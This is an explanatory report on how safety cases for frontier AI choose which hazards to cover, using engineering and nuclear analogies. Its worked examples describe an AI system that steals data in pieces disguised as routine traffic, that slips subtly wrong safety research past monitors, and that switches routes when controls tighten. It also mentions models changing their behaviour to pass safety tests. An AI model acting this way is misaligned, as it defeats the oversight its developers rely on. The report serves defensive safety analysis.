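# Scoping hazards in safety cases for frontier AI: bounding scenarios, hazard lists and hidden failure modes

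## Safety cases and the two ways to decide what they cover

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have used safety cases for about 60 years, most notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Researchers, governments and companies now want to use them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs.

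Whoever writes a safety case has to decide which hazards it covers. One approach is to pick a few severe scenarios and base the protections on them. The other is to list as many of the system's possible failures as analysts can find and address each one. The choice matters most for dangers nobody has thought of yet, since a safety case can be sound on every hazard it covers and still omit the one that causes harm.

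### From the top claim down to the evidence

Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with design rules. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance once meant following rules for how products were designed. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this history and the change that followed, in which whoever writes a safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe and has to argue that it is safe.

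*Safety cases at AISI* (2024), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, starts from a British defence standard under which a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and must concern "a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a chatbot that people can reach only through the company's servers, with staff watching for misuse, therefore does not carry over to the same model once anyone can download it.

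The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes the case, a separate party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. British nuclear law is a strict version of this. An operator needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and a standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case. Under the 2026 consultation edition of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the operator owns the case and inspectors judge whether it meets the law. For AI companies that regulate themselves, Buhl and colleagues sketch a lighter process, in which one team writes the case, another reviews it and senior management decides whether to release. In both settings, whoever writes the case must keep it current as the system changes.

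Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope (the conditions under which it holds), objectives, arguments and evidence. In their illustration, the objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk in its deployment. It rests on the claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. That claim has one sub-claim for each dangerous capability, stating that the model falls short of a particular red line. Evidence such as evaluation results and reports from red-teamers (people who attack the system to find its weaknesses) supports each sub-claim. Buhl and colleagues mean only to illustrate the structure, and do not claim that such a case would be sound even for near-term systems. In a full case, AISI would also include arguments about the company's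 safety culture and staff training.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, apply a stricter requirement from their work on critical systems such as aircraft flight control. The sub-claims together must entail the claim above them, and wherever a claim is split into parts, a side-claim must establish that the parts add up to the whole. That side-claim is where the argument has to address scope. Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot help build a biological weapon, cannot carry out a major cyberattack and cannot evade human control. Even if all three claims are true and supported by excellent evidence, the top claim could be false because some other route to disaster exists. The top claim therefore depends heavily on the statement that no other route exists, which is usually harder to support than any of the sub-claims.

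Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on whether safety cases work, and add that the nature of the risks makes such data hard to produce. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Critics argue that they give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very difficult to write and to review.

### Both approaches on a water heater

A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to serious harm. For a gas water heater in the basement of a block of flats, one hazard is water far above its normal temperature in a closed tank. A *failure mode* is a specific way in which the equipment, its users or its protections go wrong and cause a hazard, such as a thermostat that sticks and never turns the burner off. A *scenario* is a sequence of events from a first cause to a harm. For example, the thermostat sticks at night, the burner runs for hours while nobody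 draws water, the pressure climbs and the tank bursts. A *control* is any measure that prevents a harm, detects its approach or limits it. The heater's main control is a relief valve, which lets hot water out before the tank reaches its limit. Because the valve can jam, some risk remains after the controls have acted. This is the *residual risk*, and somebody has to decide whether it is tolerable.

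Fields define "hazard" differently. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014), a standard for nuclear sites other than reactors, uses the word only for the source of danger, such as a gas, while others use it for the dangerous state.

An engineer using *bounding scenarios* might choose three for the heater: the tank bursts with the burner stuck at full power and every tap closed, leaking gas ignites, or a blocked flue fills the nearest flat with exhaust fumes. A scenario is bounding if controls good enough for it are also good enough for a whole group of others. For example, a relief valve that can release heat as fast as the burner supplies it at full power will also keep the tank from bursting when the thermostat reads a little low or someone enters the wrong setting. The engineer doesn't need to list those cases, so the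 safety case stays short, and the valve has a clear specification. This approach also protects against causes of overheating that nobody thought of, provided they end in the same way.

*Enumeration* means going through the heater part by part and listing what can go wrong. The thermostat can stick on, stick off or drift. The gas valve can leak, the flue can block, and the caretaker can choose a bad temperature. The analysts record the effect, the control and the remaining risk for each entry. Standard engineering methods for this include failure modes and effects analysis, which covers components one at a time, and the hazard and operability study, which covers how each process could depart from its intended course. The Department of Energy recommends these for complex operations such as chemical processing, and accepts simpler "what-if" questioning for many low-hazard facilities. Enumeration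 finds small and odd failures that someone looking for the worst case would overlook, but the list gets long and analysts can't tell from it when they have finished.

Nuclear engineers often combine the two, starting with the list. Under the Department of Energy's standard, analysts first evaluate "the complete spectrum of hazards and accidents", and for each initiating event they estimate what would happen if no preventive or mitigating control worked. They then select accidents for close analysis, with at least one bounding accident for each major type, such as fire, explosion or spill, that could expose the public to a serious dose. An accident may represent others only if its controls are similar to theirs and perform the same function, and the physical conditions it creates are at least as harsh as those the others create.

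ONR's draft principles follow the same order. The operator identifies all initiating faults that could lead to a significant dose or release, and may then group faults that the same safety measures protect against. In a probabilistic analysis, the model of a group must bound every fault in it. The operator must also add up the frequencies of the faults in a group, and may not split a fault into rarer variants to escape the requirements. For example, ONR does not insist on design basis analysis, its conservative test of whether the safety measures cope, for internal faults expected less than about once in 100,000 years. A fault expected once in 20,000 years qualifies for the analysis, but if the operator split it into ten variants, each expected once in 200,000 years, every variant would fall below the threshold.

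The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Geological Disposal GOSA Volume 3 Accident Safety Assessment*, for Britain's planned underground radioactive waste repository, also takes this approach. It reduces an initial list of initiating events to a representative set by "grouping and bounding". Listing the events first leaves a record, so a reviewer can take any entry and ask whether it belongs in its group. This is much harder when a safety case records only the bounding scenarios.

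### Where the word "bounding" comes from

The word "bounding" comes from nuclear safety and the process engineering around it. The U.S. Department of Energy's 2014 standard covers plants that handle toxic chemicals as well as radioactive material, and refers analysts to the chemical industry's guidelines for evaluating hazards. For representative accidents, it defines "bounding" as "the accident with the highest consequences among a group of similar accidents". Under an earlier edition, *DOE-STD-3009-94*, analysts were to establish "bounding accidents" retroactively for existing facilities that had no documented design basis accidents, the postulated accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand. The full phrase appears in American guidance on accidental nuclear chain reactions, where *Need For Consideration Of Beyond Design Basis Accidents* bases analyses on "bounding scenarios".

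No text on AI safety seems to use "bounding scenario" as a distinct term. Bloomfield and Rushby come closest when they describe the engineering practice of defining "justified worst-case events that bound the space", such as the largest credible tsunami. They doubt that this practice transfers easily to AI, because AI events can vary along many dimensions and it may be difficult to list a set that covers them adequately.

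Other AI terms cover part of the same idea. A threat scenario describes one route by which an attacker or a model could cause harm, but it doesn't necessarily represent other routes. The AI company Anthropic uses "risk pathways" in its risk reports to mean intermediate outcomes through which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. A worst-case assumption, such as that every user is hostile, makes one condition as bad as possible but doesn't specify which other conditions it covers. Bloomfield and Rushby see this kind of worst-case thinking in the Seoul Commitments, the voluntary safety pledges that AI companies made in 2024, and complain that nobody explained how the particular applications, hazards and environments were selected.

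### Four kinds of hidden failure mode

This report calls a failure mode hidden when the safety case does not deal with it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes that involved the flight-control software MCAS. The engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow. A failure mode can be hidden in four ways, and the water heater has an example of each.

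The simplest failure is to omit a hazard. The analysts considered only water that was too hot, but when the caretaker turns the thermostat down to save gas, *Legionella* bacteria multiply in the lukewarm tank. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of extinction from AI, expects any list of worrying AI scenarios to have similar gaps. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* calls plans built on such lists "incomplete in potentially fatal ways". Some omissions are deliberate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that safety cases in the AI alignment literature often focus on catastrophic risks, which leaves lesser harms for others to address. Bloomfield and Rushby think this focus is too narrow, because a minor risk may become intolerable when an AI system repeats it on a vast scale.

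Grouping a hazard under the wrong bounding scenario is a subtler mistake. Suppose the thermostat drifts and the water gets hot enough to scald skin, but not nearly hot enough to open the relief valve. The engineer had filed thermostat faults under the burst tank, which is the worse accident. But the valve never opens, and a child in the shower is burned. The heater needed a mixing valve at the taps, and the burst-tank scenario gave no reason to fit one. The Department of Energy standard gives a similar warning about a plant with four possible explosions. Three are functionally identical and share their controls, while the fourth is slightly smaller, is unrelated to the others and has its own controls. If the analysts let the largest explosion stand for all four, they could overlook the fourth's controls, so the standard has them analyse it separately.

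Controls can also create failure modes. The relief valve discharges very hot water, which could scald someone standing next to the outlet. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire in an aircraft's electronics bay. Engineers add a suppression system, then have to consider the hazards that arise if it fails. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, good practice is therefore to repeat the hazard analysis until the design stops producing new hazards. If analysts close the hazard list before choosing the controls, the list cannot include failures that the controls create.

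The last kind is already on the list but unresolved, so counting entries would not reveal it. The analysts noticed that ice could block the drain from the relief valve and wrote "check before winter" beside the entry, but assigned the check to nobody. An unresolved entry differs from a residual risk, which somebody has weighed and accepted. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's method, a case is finished only when its authors have refuted every recorded doubt or accepted it as a residual risk. Wrong grouping can occur only when analysts use groups, whereas unresolved entries are a particular danger of long lists, where analysts must divide their attention among hundreds of items.

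### Why frontier AI is hard to scope

Engineers know what a water heater is for, how such heaters have failed before and that next year's model will behave much like this one. Much less of this is known about frontier AI. People use the systems for open-ended purposes, and Buhl and colleagues judge it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually. Aircraft engineers can draw on long experience and extensive failure data, whereas AISI lists the lack of established theory and practice among the obstacles for AI. Capabilities change from one version to the next, and further training or better tools can raise them after release, so Buhl and colleagues include in their sketch a margin for expected improvement and require a new safety case once the system has used it up. An AI system may also respond to the controls themselves. It might change its behaviour to pass a safety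 test, and AISI reports wide disagreement among researchers about whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to contain them. The Department of Energy's nuclear screening rules let analysts dismiss an operational accident as implausible if it would take many unlikely human actions with no motive behind them, provided that nothing of the kind has ever happened, and the motives they must consider stop "short of intent to cause harm". A safety case for a frontier AI system has to cover that intent, certainly on the part of some users and possibly on the part of the system.

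## Theory: when one scenario can stand in for many

The water heater's relief valve addressed the worst accident but did not protect the child in the shower. A safety case therefore needs a more exact test than severity alone for whether one scenario can represent another.

### The coverage condition

Call the bounding scenario b, and let h be another scenario in its group. C is a set of controls, such as a relief valve plus a yearly inspection. R(h, C) is the residual risk of h under those controls, and T is the highest residual risk that counts as tolerable. Then b covers h if:

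> for every set of controls C considered, R(b, C) ≤ T implies R(h, C) ≤ T.

In other words, any design that makes b tolerable must also make h tolerable. This is much easier to disprove than to prove, because a single design that passes for b and fails for h is a counterexample, while a proof has to cover every design the developer might adopt, including a cheaper one it might switch to later.

A scenario that no design can make tolerable, such as an AI system that defeats every control it meets, also satisfies the condition. It formally covers every other scenario but gives engineers nothing to build. The developer therefore also has to show that at least one available set of controls makes the bounding scenario tolerable.

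Robust optimization, the branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that hold up in the worst of several possible scenarios, has a condition similar to the coverage condition. *Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction and Scenario Approximation for Robust Optimization* (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Khosravi, 2024) works out when scenarios can safely be deleted from a full list. It calls the shorter list sufficient if, for every available decision, its worst case is exactly as bad as the worst case on the full list. This holds if, for each deleted scenario, the shorter list keeps a single scenario that is at least as bad whatever the decision. It also holds under a less demanding condition, where the scenario that is at least as bad can differ from one decision to another.

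Whether some scenarios can stand in for another depends on the decisions available, as an invented example with two roads shows. In scenario A, an accident slows the north road to 100 minutes while the south road takes 10. In scenario B, these times are reversed. In scenario H, heavy rain slows both roads to 60 minutes. A driver who must choose one road can ignore H, because either A or B is worse for whichever road she takes. If a link road then lets her drive half of each, the trip takes 55 minutes in A, 55 in B and 60 in H. H is now the worst case for that route, even though the rain is the same. Similarly, a developer that adds a new kind of control can make a previously sound grouping of scenarios unsound.

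Fairbrother and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a list can shrink to a given length without loss is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. For a few hundred hazards, though, computing time is probably a smaller problem than the inputs. The theory requires a complete list of scenarios and a measure of how bad each decision would be in each scenario. Neither exists for frontier AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says it is unclear even which hazardous events analysts should identify.

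### From a scenario to its controls

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) sets out in its 2014 standard how analysts should choose controls for a possible accident. When they first estimate the harm without controls, they cannot count on ventilation filters, fire suppression or an operator's intervention. They can count on a sturdy container if an assessment shows that it would survive the accident, but the safety argument then depends on the container, and the facility operator may have to protect it as a safety feature.

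The analysts compare the result with a limit. If a person at the site boundary would receive a radiation dose above 25 rem, the operator must install controls of the highest safety class. From 5 to 25 rem, it should consider them. DOE prefers prevention to mitigation, equipment to rules for staff, and passive equipment to equipment that has to switch on. The analysts then repeat the calculation, assuming the controls work. Where prevention alone cannot stop a release, they add mitigating controls one at a time until the dose falls below the limit.

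A bounding scenario is a demanding case with a stated basis that a reviewer can dispute. It does not have to combine the worst imaginable value of every variable. For the spread of a radioactive plume, for instance, DOE uses unfavourable weather that can be expected in a given year, typically at the 95th percentile.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer uses an AI system for its own research, and the most severe scenario the developer can think of is that the system steals a large amount of confidential data. The developer has one control that isolates the system from outside networks and another that monitors its actions and stops the harmful ones. Residual risk is the severity of a scenario, on an arbitrary scale, multiplied by the probability that every relevant control fails. The tolerable residual risk T is 0.2, and the system attempts each scenario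 once.

The large theft has a severity of 100, so the two controls together may fail in at most 0.2/100 of attempts, or one in 500. Isolation fails in 1% of attempts, which on its own would leave a residual risk of 1, five times the limit. Monitoring may therefore miss at most 20% of the attempts that get past isolation. It misses 10%, so the residual risk is 0.1. The developer now has a design and a performance requirement for each control from this one scenario.

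It then checks two other scenarios against the same design:

| Scenario | Severity | Isolation fails | Monitoring misses | Residual risk | Tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data theft | 100 | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | Yes |
| Smaller data theft | 30 | 1% | 10% | 0.03 | Yes |
| Subtly wrong safety research | 20 | Irrelevant | 50% | 10 | No |

The large theft covers the smaller one as long as the controls work equally well against both. The smaller theft then has 30% of the large theft's residual risk whatever the controls are, so any design that passes for the large theft also passes for the smaller one.

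In the last scenario, the system gives its developers safety research containing a subtle error, and they rely on it. Isolation does not help because nothing has to leave the building, and monitoring misses half of the errors because they look like ordinary work. Although this is the least severe scenario, its residual risk is 10, which is 50 times the tolerable level, and the large theft scenario does not cover it.

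A safety margin can sometimes make up for an imperfect grouping. If h never had more than three times the residual risk of b, the developer could limit b's residual risk to a third of T. But no margin on the theft scenario would help with the research, because the developer could meet an extremely strict target for theft by improving isolation alone, which would leave the risk from the research at 10.

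Even where coverage holds, it applies to each scenario separately, so the risks also have to be added up. Ten separate ways to commit the smaller theft, each with a residual risk of 0.03, would add up to 0.3 and exceed T. Nuclear plants have to pass both kinds of test, according to Hellström (2024) of the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority. Analysis of specified accidents determines what the safety equipment must be able to do, and probabilistic analysis examines the overall risk and what contributes to it.

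### How coverage fails

The research scenario shows the most basic failure, in which the order of severity differs from the order of residual risk. The theft is five times worse than the flawed research before controls, but the research carries 100 times the risk of the theft after them. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which involved a small loss of coolant, is a real case of failed coverage. In its safety guide on analysing accidents at nuclear power plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks for special attention to accidents in which radioactive material bypasses the containment building, because the consequences can be severe even when the release is fairly small. Flawed research bypasses isolation in much the same way.

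Multiplying the two failure rates also assumes that isolation and monitoring fail independently. Suppose instead that half of isolation's failures begin with a stolen administrator password that also switches off monitoring. Both controls then fail in 0.5% of attempts, which contributes 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 to the residual risk. The other half of isolation's failures contributes 100 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.05. The large theft now has a residual risk of 0.55 and is no longer tolerable. A team that tested each control separately would still measure almost the same failure rates as before.

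Coverage itself fails when a shared cause is present in h but absent from b. For example, the bounding theft may assume a system with ordinary access, while in a smaller theft the system has obtained the administrator's password. Neither control then works against the smaller theft, so its full severity of 30 remains. DOE therefore wants backup controls to be independent of one another and of the controls they support. Under the IAEA guide, analysts go further and suppose, for each safety system they rely on, that the whole system fails during an accident. Using differently built components helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the benefit is very hard to measure, because engineers can't simply assume that such components fail independently. This seems a particular worry when one AI model monitors another and both were trained on similar data.

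Some hazards exist only because of the controls. For example, the developer might store complete records of the system's work on one server so that reviewers can check them, and these records would contain the data that isolation was protecting. The developer will have drawn up its groups before the server existed, so it won't have chosen any bounding scenario with this hazard in mind. The IAEA guide's list of typical events for nuclear plants includes a hazard of this kind, emergency cooling that starts when it isn't needed. Under the guide, analysts also review their list of events periodically during the life of the plant.

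Unlike a thermostat, an AI system with a harmful aim might look for a way around safeguards such as isolation. Suppose the developer improves isolation until theft is hopeless, and the system produces a second piece of flawed research instead of attempting theft. The risk from the large theft falls from 0.1 to zero, while the risk from research rises from 10 to 20. Overall risk has increased even though the bounding scenario is now safer. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers extend worst-case events to security by defining "design basis threats", which cover the attackers and what they might do. For an adaptive system, such a description is useful only if it assumes the attacker can choose a route after seeing the controls.

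A more capable model can change which scenario is worst even if the controls stay the same. Suppose a later model learns to send data out in small pieces that look like routine traffic, so that monitoring misses 80% of smaller thefts but still catches 90% of large ones. The smaller theft now has a residual risk of 30 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is above both the tolerable level and the large theft's unchanged risk of 0.1. The developer's original grouping was correct, and would have remained correct until monitoring missed about two-thirds of the smaller thefts. To reuse a bounding scenario for a new model, a developer therefore needs to measure the controls again on the lesser scenarios, even though bounding was meant to avoid testing them.

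### The case for bounding

However, limited testing budgets are a strong practical argument for a short list, because a long list of superficially tested scenarios may be weaker evidence than a short list tested thoroughly. Testers need about 300 independent attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that a control fails in no more than 1% of attempts. A budget of 3,000 attempts is therefore enough to establish this for ten scenarios. If the team spreads the same budget over 300 scenarios, each gets ten attempts. Even if the control holds in all ten, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 26% of the time. That would be useless for the theft scenario, where isolation has to be far more reliable.

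Having few scenarios also lets analysts study several effects of each one, which they would be unlikely to do with 500. Under the IAEA guide, they examine how a loss of coolant affects core cooling, pressure in the containment and the spread of radioactive material. For pressurized water reactors, they also consider, among other effects, whether cold water could damage the hot reactor vessel and whether dilution of the boron, which absorbs neutrons, could restart the nuclear reaction.

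Bounding also encourages general controls, which, like the relief valve, can stop hazards that nobody listed. A developer that works through a list entry by entry may end up with a filter for each known method of theft, and a new method would get past them all. A developer that starts from the worst theft is more likely to cut the system off from outside networks, which also stops network theft by methods nobody has thought of. Nuclear engineers take a similar approach to the containment building. Under the IAEA guide, they must assume that the core melts, whatever they have done to prevent it, and a low estimated frequency is not a sufficient reason to leave the containment unprotected. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related method, in which a simple protection system keeps a reactor within safe limits by measuring a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature and flow, without needing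 a detailed model of the core.

Under some conditions, this benefit can be proved mathematically. *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that in linear robust optimization, a decision that protects against a few separate scenarios also protects against every blend of them, so nobody has to list the blends. If a design keeps the loss at or below T in scenarios A and B, then the loss in a scenario halfway between them is the average of the two, which cannot exceed T either. Some physical quantities behave roughly like this over a limited range. But it is hard to say what would lie halfway between stealing data and falsifying research, or why controls that stop both would also stop it.

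Some guarantees about unseen cases don't require them to be blends of old ones. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes the "scenario approach", in which engineers draw scenarios at random and find a solution that works for all of them. With enough scenarios, the theory limits the probability that the solution fails on a new one, provided the draws are independent and come from the same distribution as future cases. Neither experts who pick severe scenarios by hand nor attackers sample this way, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a set of bounding scenarios. Bounding scenarios still help with unlisted hazards, but only those that have to pass through a control the developer has built.

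The most AI-specific argument for bounding concerns intent. An AI system might sabotage its work because training gave it a strange goal, or because a hostile user persuaded it to. Its motive affects which actions it chooses, but a barrier that blocks an action blocks it whatever the motive. So if the controls keep the risk tolerable against the most harmful actions open to the system, they do so for every motive, and also for mistakes that consist of the same actions. Analysts then don't have to predict the goals of a system that nobody fully understands. DOE treats human error similarly. When an error would cause an accident, analysts generally assume that it will happen at some point unless they have a reason for a lower estimate, so they don't need to explain why people make errors.

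This is the one place where a worst-case assumption comes close to satisfying the coverage condition, but it depends on testers finding the most harmful actions. If they are less capable than the system they stand in for, they may overlook strategies that it would find, and the worst case in the safety case will be milder than the real one. They also need to know which harms to look for. Testers told to steal data would never discover the flawed research, however hostile they assumed the system to be.

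### One scenario for each demand

The main repair is to choose the most severe scenario for each demand on the controls, rather than a single one overall. Nuclear practice already works this way. The IAEA guide recommends several bounding scenarios for each category of events, chosen so that together they present the greatest challenge to every acceptance criterion, such as a limit on fuel temperature or containment pressure. Analysts may merge several events into one scenario, or exaggerate its consequences, so that it covers the whole group. They may also have to assume that the same safety system runs at its lowest performance in one calculation and its highest in another, depending on which is worse for the criterion.

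In the worked example, the controls must stop stolen data from leaving, and they must also detect subtle errors in flawed research. Flawed research has a severity of 20, so a flawed result may get through in at most 1% of attempts, but monitoring misses 50%. The developer could have a separate team replicate every important result, a control that work on the theft scenario would not have suggested. If replication misses 2% of the errors that monitoring missed, the residual risk is 20 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.2, which is just tolerable. This second bounding scenario also covers less severe errors, provided they are no harder to detect.

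So the repair handles the mismatch between severity and residual risk well. It can also handle shared causes if the developer treats the loss of both controls at once as a separate scenario. The developer must still repeat the analysis to account for hazards that the controls create and for changes in capability. An adaptive system remains dangerous as long as there is any route for which nobody has written down a demand.

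Combinations of scenarios are harder to bound. Suppose the system produces a burst of suspicious research results and steals data while the reviewers are busy with them. Monitoring then misses 60% of large thefts instead of 10%, and the residual risk rises to 0.6, three times the tolerable level, even though the controls were adequate for each scenario separately. Merging events into one scenario would reveal this, but ten demands can be combined in 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Analysts would have to decide which combinations to test, and the analysis would lose some of the brevity that made bounding attractive.

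Optimization theory offers some hope that a short list of scenarios could be enough, under conditions that AI controls may not meet. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) explains that in convex problems, where any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, the best design is determined by at most as many scenarios as there are quantities the designer can adjust. A developer with five adjustable controls would then need at most five scenarios, if it could find the right ones. In non-convex problems the number can be larger, and *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) adds that a scenario may help determine the design even though the finished design meets it with room to spare. Analysts may have to remove scenarios one by one, solving the problem again each time, to find out which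 ones matter. Many decisions about AI controls are yes-or-no, such as whether to give the system internet access, and such decisions make a problem non-convex.

The hardest part is deriving the list of demands. Nuclear engineers can start from the physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the fuel itself, its metal cladding, the cooling circuit and the containment. A release from the reactor core has to get past these barriers, so engineers can set criteria for each one. Frontier AI has no agreed set of barriers that every harm must cross. If a developer derives the demands from its existing controls, the list will cover what isolation and theft monitoring must do but omit flawed research, which neither control was built to stop. A list of demands is shorter than a list of scenarios and easier for a reviewer to question, but if it leaves out one demand, it misses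 every hazard that demand would have covered.

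## Theory: why a hazard list cannot be shown to be complete

If a developer can't be sure of its list of demands, it might instead try to go through the system methodically and write down everything that could go wrong. Engineers have several procedures for this, but each divides the system differently, so analysts who use different procedures tend to notice different hazards.

*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) uses an automatic train door as an example. A controller opens and closes the door, using sensors to detect whether anyone is in the doorway. The system is simple enough to analyse with all three main methods.

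### Three ways to analyse a train door

Reliability engineers developed *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) for physical equipment, and first applied it to weapons in 1949. Analysts list the components, then the ways each can fail to do its job, then the causes and effects of each failure. One row for the door might cover a doorway sensor that always reports "clear" (the failure mode) because its lens is dirty (the cause), so the door closes on a passenger (the effect). In an extended version, analysts also rate the severity and probability of each effect to rank the rows.

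FMEA works well for parts that break or wear out. But analysts consider one failure at a time, so they miss accidents that require two failures, as well as accidents in which nothing fails. For example, a sensor designed to detect obstacles at waist height could miss a toddler standing in the doorway. The sensor would be working as specified, so there would be no failure mode to list. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a real accident of this type, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded, their sensors produced false signals, as engineers would expect. Nobody had put this in the software requirements, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above Mars.

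In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team looks for departures from what the designers intended. It takes one part of the design, states what should happen there, and combines a quantity such as flow with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". In a chemical plant, the team would ask about no flow or reverse flow in a pipe. For the train door, it would mostly apply the guide words to information, such as the signal that someone is in the doorway. Here "no" means the door closes on a passenger, "more" means false alarms keep the train at the platform, and "other than" might mean the controller is reading the signal from a different door. For each deviation, the team looks for causes and consequences, judges whether the existing protections are adequate and suggests changes. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), an international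 standard, also gives guidance on preparation, documentation and follow-up.

The guide words can lead a team to problems that don't begin with a broken part, such as two swapped cables. However, if the design intention is dangerous, there may be no deviation to find. Suppose the designers intended the door to open whenever the train stops. If the train stops at a red signal between stations, the door will open, which is dangerous but doesn't deviate from the design intention.

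System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not any component has failed. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of which people or components command which others and what feedback they receive. They then ask how each command could be unsafe: it could be missing, given in the wrong situation, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it could stop too soon or last too long. Finally they write loss scenarios, which explain why a command might be unsafe in one of these ways.

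Thomas lists three losses for the door: a passenger falls out of the train, a closing door hits someone, or people can't get out in an emergency. He then works out when a command to open the door would be hazardous:

| Train | Emergency? | Position | Is opening the door hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Either | Any | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | Only if the command comes too late |
| Stopped | No | Away from a platform | Yes |
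| Stopped | No | At a platform | No |

The third row covers the red signal that the HAZOP team could have missed. The first row raises a harder problem. During a fire on a moving train, passengers may fall out if the door opens and may be trapped if it stays shut. Thomas suggests solving this outside the door controller, by letting passengers escape into the next car. For the loss scenarios, he considers a command to close the door on someone. The controller might wrongly treat the doorway as clear because a sensor failed, its signal arrived late, or the designers never provided one.

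STPA can miss hazards too. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure doesn't usually show which components are physically close together or how a fire could spread. If the door's wiring runs beside a heater that can overheat, an FMEA analyst asking what could damage the wiring may be more likely to notice than an STPA analyst. Leveson and Thomas still report that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and more, but they helped develop STPA and so are not neutral.

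### Completeness depends on the description

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command "provably complete". This is logically plausible, since a command is either given or not given, and a given command can be unsafe only in its content, timing or duration. Thomas also shows how a computer could generate every combination of controller, command and situation, so that engineers only have to cross out the harmless ones. The resulting list must include every hazardous command that can be built from the controllers, commands, variables and hazards the engineers entered.

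But that guarantee doesn't cover what they left out. Thomas marks a door that stays shut at a routine stop as "not hazardous" because it leads to none of his three hazards, and notes that the answer would change if the analysis also covered inconvenience to passengers. The analysis also misses a more serious case. If the door closes on the coat of someone standing on the platform, the departing train could drag her along. None of the three losses describes this, and the table has no column for what might be stuck in the door. Thomas meant the example only as an illustration, but even with a much larger table, an engineer who checked every cell would miss any hazard that had no cell.

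Proving that a hazard list is complete requires a fixed set of possibilities. Mathematicians can check every position in a chess endgame because the rules determine what can happen. But engineers have to choose how to describe a train and its surroundings, and they can't show from the description alone that it is adequate. Showing this is harder still for frontier AI because its uses are open-ended.

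Analysts can always make a list logically complete by adding a catch-all entry. For example, every accident involving a door is caused either by "the door opens at the wrong time" or by "something else". Thomas finds that analysts often use a similar catch-all for software, a single box labelled "software failure" that they never break down. This gives little help to the people who have to make the software safe.

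A hazard list also has no natural stopping point. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work backwards through its possible causes. Almost any cause can be divided further, and Thomas observes that analysts often stop when the causes are no longer obvious, even though subtle causes may matter most. He reproduces part of a fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The tree includes a warning that doesn't appear on the air traffic controller's screen and a warning that the controller dismisses as a false alarm, but it omits a warning that appears and that the controller doesn't see.

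### How combinations grow

Even a complete list of individual failures would omit combinations of them. A system with 20 elements has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Analysts who spent 15 minutes on each would need about 330 hours, or more than eight working weeks. If the order of events matters, there are 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples. Adding a safeguard as a 21st element adds 20 unordered pairs and 190 unordered triples, so even a safeguard that works makes the list longer.

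Engineers don't have to examine every combination separately if they understand how the parts interact. Thomas reproduces a fault tree for a hot water tank from the original Bell Laboratories study of the method. The tank ruptures only if the relief valve fails and something also prevents the gas from shutting off, so analysts can ignore all combinations in which the relief valve works. In the train example, three yes-or-no variables give eight situations, but Thomas needs only four rows because some variables don't matter once others are known. These shortcuts depend on knowing which interactions are harmless, and engineers know much less about this for an AI system whose behaviour comes from training than for a water tank.

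### When the argument itself is wrong

Aviation offers some evidence that listing hazards is harder than dealing with the listed ones. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from failing to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace all modern aircraft failures to an earlier stage, when engineers are supposed to establish that the requirements deal with every hazard.

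An estimate of risk that rests on a hazard list is therefore conditional on the list being good enough. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then:

> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

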